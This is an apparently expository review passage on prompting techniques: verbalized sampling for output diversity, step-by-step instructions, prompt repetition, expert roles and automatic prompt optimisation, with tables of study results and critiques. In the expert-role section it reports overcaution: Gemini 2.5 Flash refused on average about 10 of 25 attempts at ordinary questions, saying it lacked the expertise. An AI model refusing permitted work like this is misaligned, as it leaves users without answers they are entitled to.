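Verbalized Sampling produced more varied answers than direct prompting on every model tested and all three tasks. It also beat the plain list in 26 of 28 comparisons; the list was slightly ahead for poems by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. This is good evidence that the method increases variety across these model families, but only ten models were tested, so the result may not hold for every model.

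The gain varies widely. On poems, Verbalized Sampling added 4.6 points over direct prompting on GPT-4.1 and 15.6 on Llama 3.1 70B. On jokes, it added 42.8 points on Claude Sonnet 4 but only 9.8 on DeepSeek-R1 and 16.8 on o3. Those two are reasoning models whose jokes were already quite varied under direct prompting, so they had less to gain. Since most current flagship models also reason before answering, their gains on jokes may be closer to those of DeepSeek-R1 and o3. This pattern doesn't hold for stories, where DeepSeek-R1 gained more than any other model.

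The advantage over a plain list also depends on the model family and the task. For the two Claude models, asking for probabilities added about 9 points on jokes and almost nothing on poems. For the two GPT-4.1 models, it added about 2 points on jokes and 5 on poems.

### Do larger models benefit more?

Zhang and colleagues report that more capable models benefit more, and they keep this claim in the 2026 abstract of *Verbalized Sampling* for the machine-learning conference ICML. They base it on two comparisons, GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the standard prompt raised the poem score by 6.4 points on the smaller models and 9.6 on the larger ones.

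The table below separates the pairs and adds the other two tasks. Each figure is the gain of the standard prompt over direct prompting.

| Task | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 6.4 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 14.8 |
| Stories | 10.4 | 10.2 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| Jokes | 36.6 | 33.2 | 37.6 | 36.8 |

The larger model gained more in only one of the six comparisons, Gemini on poems. Most of the other differences are small enough to be noise. With the VS-CoT variant, the larger model's gain on poems was more than twice the smaller one's in both pairs, which supports the claim better, but the smaller models again gained more on stories and jokes. The evidence for a general trend is therefore weak.

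### Human ratings and quality

An embedding score can rise without readers noticing a difference, so Zhang and colleagues also asked people to rate the similarity of pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). They used one model per task: Gemini 2.5 Pro for poems, DeepSeek-R1 for stories and Qwen3 235B for jokes.

| Task | Direct | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
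| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

On jokes, the human ratings and the embeddings both showed that nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. On stories, the raters saw almost no benefit from the list but a clear one from Verbalized Sampling. The story result is the best evidence that asking for probabilities adds a benefit beyond that of the list. However, it comes from 30 pairs per method and task, most of them rated by only one person. Each task also used a single model, so the result can't show whether readers would notice the same difference in stories by Claude or GPT.

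Verbalized Sampling lowered the average quality of the outputs compared with direct prompting. On a 100-point scale, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, scores fell by 0.9 points for poems, 2.8 for stories and 1.2 for jokes. Some individual models' scores changed more. The score for Llama's poems fell from 48.7 to 41.5 and that for GPT-4.1's from 68.6 to 63.7, while the score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's poems rose from 60.6 to 69.7. That rise is somewhat suspect because the model was grading its own work.

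Two further experiments tested for side effects. On 300 short factual questions, the share of correct first answers rose from 31.0% with direct prompting to 32.9% with Verbalized Sampling, though Qwen's fell from 41.6% to 38.1%. On 353 harmful requests to six models, the refusal rate fell from 98.2% to 97.5%.

### When in training the variety disappears

Tulu 3 is a family of open models built on Llama 3.1 70B, and its developers published a checkpoint from each stage of post-training. Zhang and colleagues used these checkpoints to see when poems lose their variety. The base model scored 45.4 for variety. With direct prompting, the score fell to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample conversations, and to 10.8 after preference training. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30 throughout, about two thirds of the base model's score.

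The checkpoints support the practical claim that a prompt can recover variety that direct prompting doesn't reach, but they fit the theory less well. Of the 34.6 points lost under direct prompting, 24.6 (71%) were lost before preference training began, so typicality bias in preference ratings can't account for them. Preference training did halve the remaining variety, as one would expect from the theory. The prompt is just as useful if the loss has a different cause, so its success isn't evidence for typicality bias.

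### Tasks with a known distribution

For some tasks, researchers can compare the model's answers with a correct distribution or the distribution of human answers. Zhang and colleagues asked eight models 40 questions that each had at least 20 right answers, such as naming a US state, and collected 100 answers per question. Direct prompting produced 10% of the right answers, asking for a plain list produced 64%, and Verbalized Sampling produced 67%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the plain list scored one percentage point higher than Verbalized Sampling.

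The request for probabilities mattered more in a simulation of charity appeals. One model tried to persuade another, which played a potential donor, to give up to $2 to Save the Children. Zhang and colleagues compared the simulated donations with those of real people in the same situation. They measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0 for a perfect match. Averaged over nine models, the gap was 0.423 for direct prompting, 0.323 for a list and 0.213 for Verbalized Sampling. Verbalized Sampling improved on direct prompting for all nine models, and the list did better only on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The match for individual conversations improved only slightly, so the method made the spread of donations more realistic but was not much better at predicting how much each person would give.

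In the best-performing version of this experiment, the model chose how many candidate replies to write and the program picked one at random. A version that picked from five candidates by their stated probabilities scored 0.268. This comparison gives no sign that using the probabilities helped, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the two versions also differ in the number of candidates.

### An independent comparison with a plain list

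Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, left Verbalized Sampling out of their main experiments because it performed about as well as, or worse than, their plain request for all possible answers. Their comparison, published in an appendix, covers two models, GPT-4o and Llama 8B.

Their measure, diversity coverage, rewards answers for being both distinct and good. It removes duplicates, adds up the quality scores of the remaining answers and divides by the highest possible total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to an open-ended question, and 40 of them are distinct, with those 40 averaging 4 out of 10 for quality. Its coverage is 160 out of 1,000, or 16%. For questions with a fixed set of right answers, coverage is the share of those answers that the model found.

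Liu and colleagues tested four prompts, which put the request for answers in either the user's message or the system prompt, with or without a request for probabilities. The system prompt with probabilities follows the wording of Zhang and colleagues, except that it asks for all possible responses instead of five. The table gives coverage in percent after 100 answers, for 23 questions with fixed answers and 92 open-ended ones.

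| Prompt | Fixed: Llama 8B | Fixed: GPT-4o | Open: Llama 8B | Open: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User message, plain | 92.4 | 92.8 | 16.2 | 16.5 |
| User message, with probabilities | 93.8 | 87.2 | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| System prompt, plain | 83.0 | 76.3 | 14.9 | 11.1 |
| System prompt, with probabilities | 89.3 | 77.6 | 15.3 | 11.1 |

In the user's message, asking for probabilities helped Llama 8B slightly on fixed questions and lowered GPT-4o's score by 5.6 points. On open-ended questions it hurt both models, GPT-4o more. If more capable models benefited more, one would expect the opposite, though two models are too few to establish a trend. In the system prompt, asking for probabilities raised Llama 8B's coverage of the fixed questions by 6.3 points and made little or no difference elsewhere. With or without probabilities, the system prompt did worse than the plain user message in every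 column. For GPT-4o on fixed questions, the plain request scored 16.5 points lower in the system prompt than in the user's message, a far larger difference than adding probabilities made in either place. Whether Verbalized Sampling appears to help can therefore depend on the baseline.

These results don't directly contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, because the experiments differ in models, temperature and measure. The length of the list may matter most. Zhang and colleagues asked for five responses in each of six calls. If a model gave the same five every time, 75 of the 435 possible pairs of responses would be exact copies. Asking for all possible answers puts more of them in one list, which avoids much of this repetition and leaves less for the probabilities to improve.

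Liu and colleagues found that answer quality declines towards the end of a list, and that models write better individual answers when they produce one at a time. Zhang and colleagues saw the same trade-off between quantity and quality when they varied the number of candidates from 1 to 20.

Liu and colleagues also gave their plain list request to several 2026 models. Out of 50 answers per open-ended question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced an average of 24.2 distinct ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.7 and GPT-5.4 27.0. The researchers did not test Verbalized Sampling on these models, but these figures would be a stronger baseline for such a test than results from direct prompting.

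## Asking for step-by-step reasoning, repeating the question and assigning an expert role

Some prompting techniques leave the question unchanged and make a fixed addition: an instruction to think step by step, a second copy of the whole prompt, or an opening sentence such as "You are a world-class physics expert". A user can apply all three to any model that accepts text. Step-by-step instructions and repeated prompts have raised accuracy on many models that otherwise answer without reasoning first, but they help much less on models that already reason before answering. Expert roles have rarely raised accuracy on factual questions with either kind of model.

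### Why written reasoning can help

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of processing layers. A model that answers at once has only a limited number of computing steps in sequence before it commits to the first word of its answer. If it writes out intermediate steps, each one becomes input for the tokens that follow. To multiply 17 by 24, for instance, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then only has to add the two numbers. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. The model first draws some reasoning r and then an answer y that depends on it:

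r ~ π_θ(r | p, x), then y ~ π_θ(y | p, x, r)

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) makes the argument precise. Without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Deciding whether a long list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones is outside that class. With T written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the length adds more. Both papers describe what a transformer could do with the right weights, which doesn't guarantee that a trained model will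 write useful steps.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that one sentence was enough to produce step-by-step reasoning. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", a form of prefill, and let the model continue. They then called the model again with that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get the final answer. Recent Claude models reject prefill, so users now usually give the sentence as an instruction.

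On text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, the sentence raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Google's PaLM improved by similar amounts, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. The gain did not come merely from extra words in the prompt, since irrelevant sentences did not help. With "Abrakadabra!" in the same place, text-davinci-002 scored 15.5% on MultiArith.

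The technique had limits even then. Kojima and colleagues found it ineffective on smaller models, and on a test of common sense it lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the result depended on how they asked for the final answer. Reasoning raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% with one phrasing and lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% with another. Guessing would score about 50%, so the 12.7% baseline probably reflects replies in the wrong form more than a lack of reasoning.

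*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) later found the same division between tasks. It reviewed published results and tested 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that step-by-step reasoning brought large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, direct answers were almost as accurate as reasoned ones unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign.

### Repeated trials on eight models

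By 2025 the benefit was smaller. In the Wharton School report *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each question 25 times with each of three prompts. One prompt told the model to "think step by step", another told it to answer directly without explanation or thinking, and the third did not specify how to answer.

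Step-by-step reasoning generally raised average accuracy, compared with direct answers, in the five models that were not reasoning models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The gain was 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini's gain of 4.4 points was not statistically significant. Replies took 5 to 15 seconds longer, an increase of 35% to 600%.

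The results differ when a question counts as solved only if all 25 answers are right. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10.1 points and GPT-4o showed no significant change, while the other three models did worse, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which lost 17.2 points. A model samples its reasoning as well as its answer, so two attempts can reason differently and reach different conclusions, even on a question the model would have got right without reasoning first.

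A small error rate on easy questions greatly reduces the share of questions a model gets right in all 25 attempts. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. A model that answers directly gets the easy ones right every time and the hard ones right 10% of the time. With reasoning, it gets the hard ones right 30% of the time but gets the easy ones wrong 3% of the time. Its average accuracy rises from 55% to 63.5%. But the chance of answering an easy question correctly all 25 times falls to 0.97²⁵, or 47%, so the share of questions with a perfect record falls from 50% to about 23%. Someone who needs the same right answer every time could therefore reject the reasoning prompt even though it raises average accuracy.

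The measured gain from asking for step-by-step reasoning also depends on the baseline. An instruction to answer directly stops a model from reasoning when it might otherwise do so unasked. When Meincke and colleagues gave no such instruction and did not prescribe a format, most replies included a short piece of reasoning before the answer. They found that asking for reasoning had little effect on models that do this by default. Part of the measured gain is therefore better described as the harm done by forbidding reasoning.

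### Why reasoning models gain so little

The other three models in the Wharton tests were reasoning models. Step-by-step instructions raised average accuracy by 2.9 points on o3-mini and 3.1 on o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly all 25 times fell by 13.1 points. Replies took 20% to 80% longer, or an extra 10 to 20 seconds.

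The gain is so small because reasoning models are trained to write a chain r regardless of any instruction about it in the prompt p. The baseline and the step-by-step prompt therefore both produce reasoning, and the gain Δ_θ shrinks towards zero. More reasoning is also unlikely to help a model that already reasons too much. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes models that respond to a three-step problem with a thirty-step trace full of checking and rephrasing.

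All eight models in the Wharton tests are now old, and current models that always reason before answering can't give the direct answers needed to repeat the comparison.

### Older and newer models on coding tasks

If training gradually takes over the work of a prompt, a technique should help newer models less than older ones. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested this on 218 tasks that each required a Python function. They compared an older and a newer model from each of three families, using five prompts:

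- the task alone, which served as the baseline
- the task with two examples
- an instruction to explain the answer step by step
- a contrastive prompt, which combined that instruction with correct examples and deliberately wrong explanations
- an instruction to express all the reasoning steps in code

With six models and three runs, this produced 19,620 outputs. Rudyk and colleagues dropped 23 tasks because at least one reply contained no usable code, which left 195. The table shows how many of the remaining tasks each model solved, averaged over the three runs, and how each technique changed that number.

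| Model | Task alone | Two examples | Step by step | Contrastive | Reasoning in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 | −3.3 |

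Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the techniques' gains change differently with newer models in each family: they shrink or turn negative on the newer GPT model, persist on Qwen and are mixed on Mistral. Their figures only partly support this conclusion.

In this study, only the gain from two examples was clearly smaller on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Step-by-step instructions helped neither model, and the contrastive prompt helped GPT-4o at least as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even the difference in the gain from examples is uncertain. The study partially replicates earlier work by Khojah and colleagues, whose two examples raised GPT-4o's success rate on the same 195 tasks from 47.7% to 51.6%. That is about 7.6 tasks, close to the gain on GPT-3.5 Turbo in the table.

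On Qwen, three of the four techniques hurt the older model, so they had no gains that could persist in the newer one. The newer model gained clearly only from the contrastive prompt. Its baseline varied between 69 and 75 tasks from run to run, so a difference of one or two tasks means little.

The results changed most between the two Mistral models. Step-by-step instructions and reasoning in code helped the older model and hurt the newer one, while the two techniques that use examples helped both. But the older model has 7 billion parameters and the newer one has about 123 billion, so the change may be due to size rather than generation. All six models also date from before most flagship models reasoned by default.

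The wording may also have weakened the step-by-step prompt, which asked for a function in one code block as well as an explanation. If a model writes the code first, the explanation can't improve it.

### Repeating the whole prompt

A transformer relates tokens to one another through a mechanism called attention. In most language models, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. If a prompt lists four possible answers before the question, the model processes those answers without taking the question into account, although later tokens can still attend to the answers.

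Token i of a prompt can draw on only the first i tokens, but if a prompt of n tokens is repeated, the same token in the second copy can draw on n + i tokens, including the whole first copy. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) describes repetition as a way for a model that reads in one direction to come closer to reading in both.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) at Google compared sending a query once with sending it twice in a row, with nothing in between. They tested seven models from four developers: two versions each of Gemini, GPT and Claude, and DeepSeek V3. When they told the models not to reason, repetition improved performance on every model. It did significantly better in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worse in none, counting p-values below 0.1 as significant. That threshold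 is lenient, but chance alone would produce only about 3.5 significant results in each direction.

Consistent with this explanation, repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question than when they came after it. It helped most on two tasks designed to show the effect. On one, which asks for the 25th name in a list of 50, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the content of the second copy mattered.

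When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repetition won 5 of 28 comparisons, lost 1 and tied 22. They point out that written reasoning often begins by restating part of the question. The restated words come after the full prompt, so they partly serve as a second copy. The experiment used the same kinds of model with an added instruction to reason, so it doesn't directly measure how repetition affects models trained to reason. They do note, however, that such models often learn to repeat the user's request.

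Repeating only part of a prompt may not improve answers. In *Asking Again and Again* (2024), repeating just the question neither helped nor hurt on three sets of reading and factual questions. This may be because the accompanying passage still appeared only once.

Nor does full repetition always help small open models. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, found that it raised the average score of Qwen2.5 3B on seven tests from 66.9% to 68.5%, but the results on MMLU were worse for two of the three models they tried:

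| Model | MMLU, prompt once | MMLU, prompt twice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.5% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 74.0% | 72.9% |

MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so the drop on Qwen is too large to be due to chance. The Google tests found no losses, but that result therefore doesn't hold for every model.

Repetition also doubles the number of input tokens and the memory needed to store the processed prompt. It usually adds little time because a model can process input tokens in parallel, whereas it must write output tokens one by one. Leviathan and colleagues measured longer waits only on Claude, and only for very long requests. Widjaja and colleagues add fewer tokens by repeating only the words that the model finds hardest to predict. Their method uses the model's internal states and needs a small program trained for each model, so it isn't a black-box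 method and customers can't use it on GPT, Gemini or Claude.

Most prompts with an image put it before the question, so the model processes the image without information about what to look for. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated both the image and the question. This raised the average score over 12 tests by 1.7 points on GPT-5.4 mini, 1.1 on Gemini 3 Flash and 1.3 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

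They also compared direct answers with the tests' default prompts, which allow reasoning. For text alone, repeating the question added 3.1 points to Qwen2.5 32B's average score with direct answers but only 0.7 with the default prompts. For images, the gain on the related Qwen2.5-VL 32B was about the same either way, at 1.3 and 1.4 points. A model can restate a question as it reasons, but it can't copy an image into its reasoning, and the words it writes don't change what it has already computed for the original.

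### Assigning an expert role

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all recommended giving a model a role. In *Playing Pretend*, another Wharton report, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether this improves factual accuracy. They used four models from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and o4-mini) and two from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The models answered the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each model answered each question 25 times with each prompt.

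The roles included experts in eight fields, a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a toddler who believes the moon is made of cheese. On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably improved on the baseline for any model, even when the expert's field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, no expert role produced a significant gain for five of the six models, and there were nine significant losses. The three non-expert roles often lowered accuracy, and all three did so for o4-mini on GPQA Diamond.

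There were a few exceptions, all on Gemini:

- On Gemini 2.0 Flash, five expert roles improved MMLU-Pro scores. The engineering expert added 8.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 14.8.
- On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the young child added 9.8 points on GPQA Diamond.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer when its role did not match the subject. It declined an average of 10.56 out of 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

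Basil and colleagues regard the two gains as quirks of particular models. In a study with dozens of comparisons, a few will look significant by chance. The five expert roles on Gemini 2.0 Flash also share one baseline, so their results aren't independent. If the baseline score happened to be low, all five roles would look better. The refusals are harder to attribute to chance, and they show that a harmless-looking role can make one model much less useful.

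The baseline also had a role of sorts, since its system prompt described the model as "a very intelligent assistant". The experiment therefore shows that a specific expert title adds little to general praise, but leaves open whether the praise itself has any effect.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer loss in a study of six open models. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a minimal description of an expert and to 66.3% with a long one. They suggest, as a possible explanation, that the description shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. Models whose training put more weight on system prompts lost more accuracy.

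Roles did better on tasks where style and format mattered. Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, in which a language model grades replies out of ten. Long expert descriptions raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered the coding score by 0.65. On two reasoning models, every role raised the scores for reasoning, coding and science. An unrelated role worked about as well as the right one, so the expertise can't have been the cause.

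*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions and found small differences overall, with the best results for advice in medicine and psychology. Language models judged these answers, and their scores may simply reflect a bias toward professional vocabulary. Lennart Meincke, who worked on both Wharton reports, told Knowledge at Wharton that roles matter less for accuracy than people once assumed but remain "immensely useful" for changing the kind of response.

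### What the addition supplies

These results suggest that an addition to a prompt helps when it supplies something the model would otherwise lack. Asking for step-by-step reasoning can make a model write intermediate steps when it would otherwise answer at once, but a reasoning model writes them anyway. An expert role gives the model some information about the tone and format the user wants, and roles have helped with those, but it adds no knowledge of subjects such as physics or law.

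The same explanation fits the effect of examples. Two sample inputs with their outputs show what a function should do, which the model may be unable to work out from a short description, however long it reasons. This would explain why, in tests by Rudyk and colleagues, GPT-4o improved with the contrastive prompt but not with the step-by-step instruction alone.

If this is right, how well a technique carries over should depend on the cause of the gap. In most model families, tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so there is reason to expect a technique that compensates for this to work in all of them. The similar gains from repeated images on GPT, Gemini and Claude are consistent with that. Whether a model reasons without being asked depends on its training, which can change between versions within a family. A step-by-step instruction can therefore stop helping when the developer releases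 a new model.

The account doesn't explain why Qwen2.5 3B did worse on MMLU when it received the prompt twice, or why examples hurt Qwen2 7B's performance. A model may also need to have learned to use what the prompt supplies. In *Replay Before You Reply*, an open model that had never seen text and images interleaved scored 48.5 with the normal prompt and 47.7 with the image and question repeated. After further training on repeated prompts, it scored 49.0 with the normal prompt and 49.7 with the repeated one.

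## Prompts found by automatic search, and whether they work on other models

Automatic prompt optimisation fits a prompt to a particular model and task, unlike an instruction such as "think step by step", which is the same for all of them. A program tries a prompt on examples with known answers, scores the results, changes the wording and repeats the process until it has used up its search budget. The final prompt may contain instructions that would help any model, or it may compensate for quirks of the model used in the search.

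### The search problem

The goal of automatic search is to find the prompt with the lowest expected loss R(p), defined in the first section. A program can't average over every question the user might ask, so it minimises the average loss on the examples it has. The resulting prompt can fit those examples too closely, so researchers need to check it on separate test questions.

With a closed model, the search program can't calculate which change of wording would lower the loss, so it has to try prompts and pay for each trial. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this cost by allowing at most B rollouts, where a rollout is one run on one example, including the scoring.

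### How GEPA works

GEPA is short for Genetic-Pareto. It can improve several prompts in a system that calls a model more than once, but the steps are easiest to follow with a single prompt:

1. GEPA divides the training examples into a feedback set and a selection set, and scores the starting prompt on every example in the selection set.
2. It picks a prompt from its pool, which at first holds only the starting prompt.
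3. It runs the target model with this prompt on a few examples from the feedback set. It records the model's output, the score and any explanation the scoring program can give, such as a compiler's error message.
4. A language model reads the prompt and these records, works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
5. GEPA runs the same few examples with the revised prompt. If the average score has risen, it scores the new prompt on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool.
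6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out, then returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set.

The "Pareto" in the name refers to the choice in step 2. Suppose the pool holds three prompts and the selection set has four questions.

| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong |
| B | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
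| C | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

GEPA drops C, because A does at least as well on every question. A is among the best prompts on three questions and B on one, so GEPA revises A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. A search that always revised the best prompt so far would never return to B, although B contains something that solves question 4. Agrawal and colleagues tested both rules on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best prompt.

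One of the tasks was HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document. The system searches once, summarises what it found and then writes a second search query. The starting prompt for the second query was a single line that named the inputs and the output. GEPA's final prompt gives advice that a person new to the task could also use. It explains that the first search often covers only one of the things the question mentions, and that the second query should target linked documents that are still missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region.

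GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score over six tasks from 45.2 to 54.9 and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 53.0 to 65.2. The searches on Qwen took about 1,800 to 7,100 rollouts per task.

### Other ways to search

GEPA has a model rewrite the prompt using an account of each failure. Score-only optimisers such as COPRO also have a model propose new instructions, but guide it only by scores. Example-selecting optimisers leave the instruction unchanged and add worked examples. BootstrapFewShot runs the target model on training questions and copies some that it answered correctly into the prompt. BootstrapRandomSearch tries many such sets and keeps the best.

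Two further optimisers, MIPROv2 and SIMBA, change both the instructions and the examples in a prompt. MIPROv2 searches over combinations of the two, using only scores. SIMBA compares successful and failed attempts, then adds either a rule drawn from the comparison or one of the successful attempts as an example.

SIMBA gets its varied attempts by running the target model at several temperatures, so it can't run as designed on recent Claude models, which reject the temperature setting. The other procedures need only a way to send the model text, read its replies, and score the answers.

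### Portable procedures and portable prompts

A search procedure can work on a new model even if the prompts it produced for an earlier model don't (see the first section). If those prompts did work on the new model, the search wouldn't have to be repeated.

*STRATEGY-INDUCT* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) offers some of the broadest evidence that a prompting procedure can carry over from one model to another. The method uses no search. It gives a model three example questions from a task, without answers, and has it write a strategy for each. The model then condenses the three strategies into one instruction, which it uses on new questions from the same task.

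The procedure was tested on three collections of tasks with 18 models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemini and GPT families. One model was run at three levels of reasoning effort, bringing the total to 60 comparisons with a baseline that combined a short description of the task with step-by-step reasoning. The procedure beat the baseline in 50 comparisons, tied in 3 and lost in 7. On BBH-Induct, a set of 23 difficult reasoning and language tasks, the average gain was 3.3 points, and results ranged from a loss of 0.8 on Mistral Nemo to a gain of 7.1 on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

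These results support the claim that the procedure helps on most models, though by different amounts. They also fit the earlier finding that reasoning models gain less from added instructions. The procedure had 7 wins, 2 ties and 3 losses on reasoning models, compared with 43 wins, 1 tie and 4 losses on the rest. The baseline described each task in only a short phrase, so part of the gain may come from a longer task description. Each model used an instruction it had written itself, so the 60 comparisons don't show whether an instruction written by one model works on another.

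A procedure can also need adjusting for each model. Agrawal and colleagues tested a version of GEPA that sometimes merges two successful prompts. With the same settings on both models, merging raised the average gain on GPT-4.1 Mini from 12.2 to 13.3 points but lowered it on Qwen3 8B from 9.6 to 7.2. They suspect the settings for when to merge did not suit Qwen.

### The chess benchmark

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested both the procedures and the prompts on chess puzzles. Chess suits this because a program can score each move exactly and with little computation, and new puzzles are always available. They took 1,118 puzzles from the website Lichess, using half for the searches and the other 559 for testing. The model receives each position as text, with a list of legal moves. Each puzzle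 takes one to five moves and counts as solved only if every move matches the reference solution.

Every search started from the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Six optimisers each ran three times on each of eight target models, except SIMBA could not run on Jev 1.13, a service that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed the rewrites for the optimisers that need a second model. Gemini itself solved 55.4% of the test puzzles, so the task left room for improvement. The study cost about $800.

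The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved, averaged over three runs. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain. The last column gives the number of optimisers that raised each model's average and the number that lowered it.

| Target model | Starting prompt | Best optimiser | With its prompts | Change | Raised / lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84 | SIMBA | 5.90 | +0.06 | 1 / 4 |
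| Jev 1.13 | 7.27 | GEPA | 9.30 | +2.03* | 5 / 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47 | GEPA | 10.44 | +1.97* | 5 / 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63 | GEPA | 12.28 | +0.65 | 1 / 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49 | GEPA | 16.28 | +1.79* | 5 / 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30 | SIMBA | 33.87 | +7.57* | 6 / 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72 | GEPA | 31.48 | −0.24 | 0 / 4 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.90 | SIMBA | 32.74 | +0.84 | 2 / 3 |

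Four of the eight models improved significantly. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved the most, solving about 42 more puzzles and overtaking Luna and Muse Spark. The other three each solved 10 or 11 more. No optimiser raised Luna's average. Two returned the starting prompt in every run, and BootstrapFewShot's worked examples lowered Luna's score by 8.5 points. Across the 47 combinations of model and optimiser, the average rose in 25, fell in 16 and stayed the same in 6. GEPA raised the average most reliably, with gains on six of the eight models.

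The significance tests are lenient. Lesort and colleagues did not adjust them for the number of comparisons, although they found 14 significant results and chance alone would produce only about two. The tests also account for variation between runs but not for the choice of puzzles, since all runs used the same 559. Sampling that many puzzles gives a score near 10% a standard error of about 1.3 points. This error is smaller for the difference between two prompts tested on the same puzzles, but gains of two points might still shrink on a new set.

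Whether a model already reasons may also affect how much it gains. With the starting prompt, Luna and Muse Spark wrote about 1,500 and 8,200 tokens per position, while the other models that produce text wrote between 12 and 15. Neither Luna nor Muse Spark gained significantly, but two models are too few to settle the point. GPT-4o Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't gain significantly either, although they answered briefly.

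Better puzzle scores did not clearly lead to better play. Lesort and colleagues had three of the models that had improved play up to ten moves from standard openings against Stockfish, a strong chess program. The optimised prompts did not significantly reduce how far the models' moves fell short of the best move on average.

### Moving the chess prompts to other models

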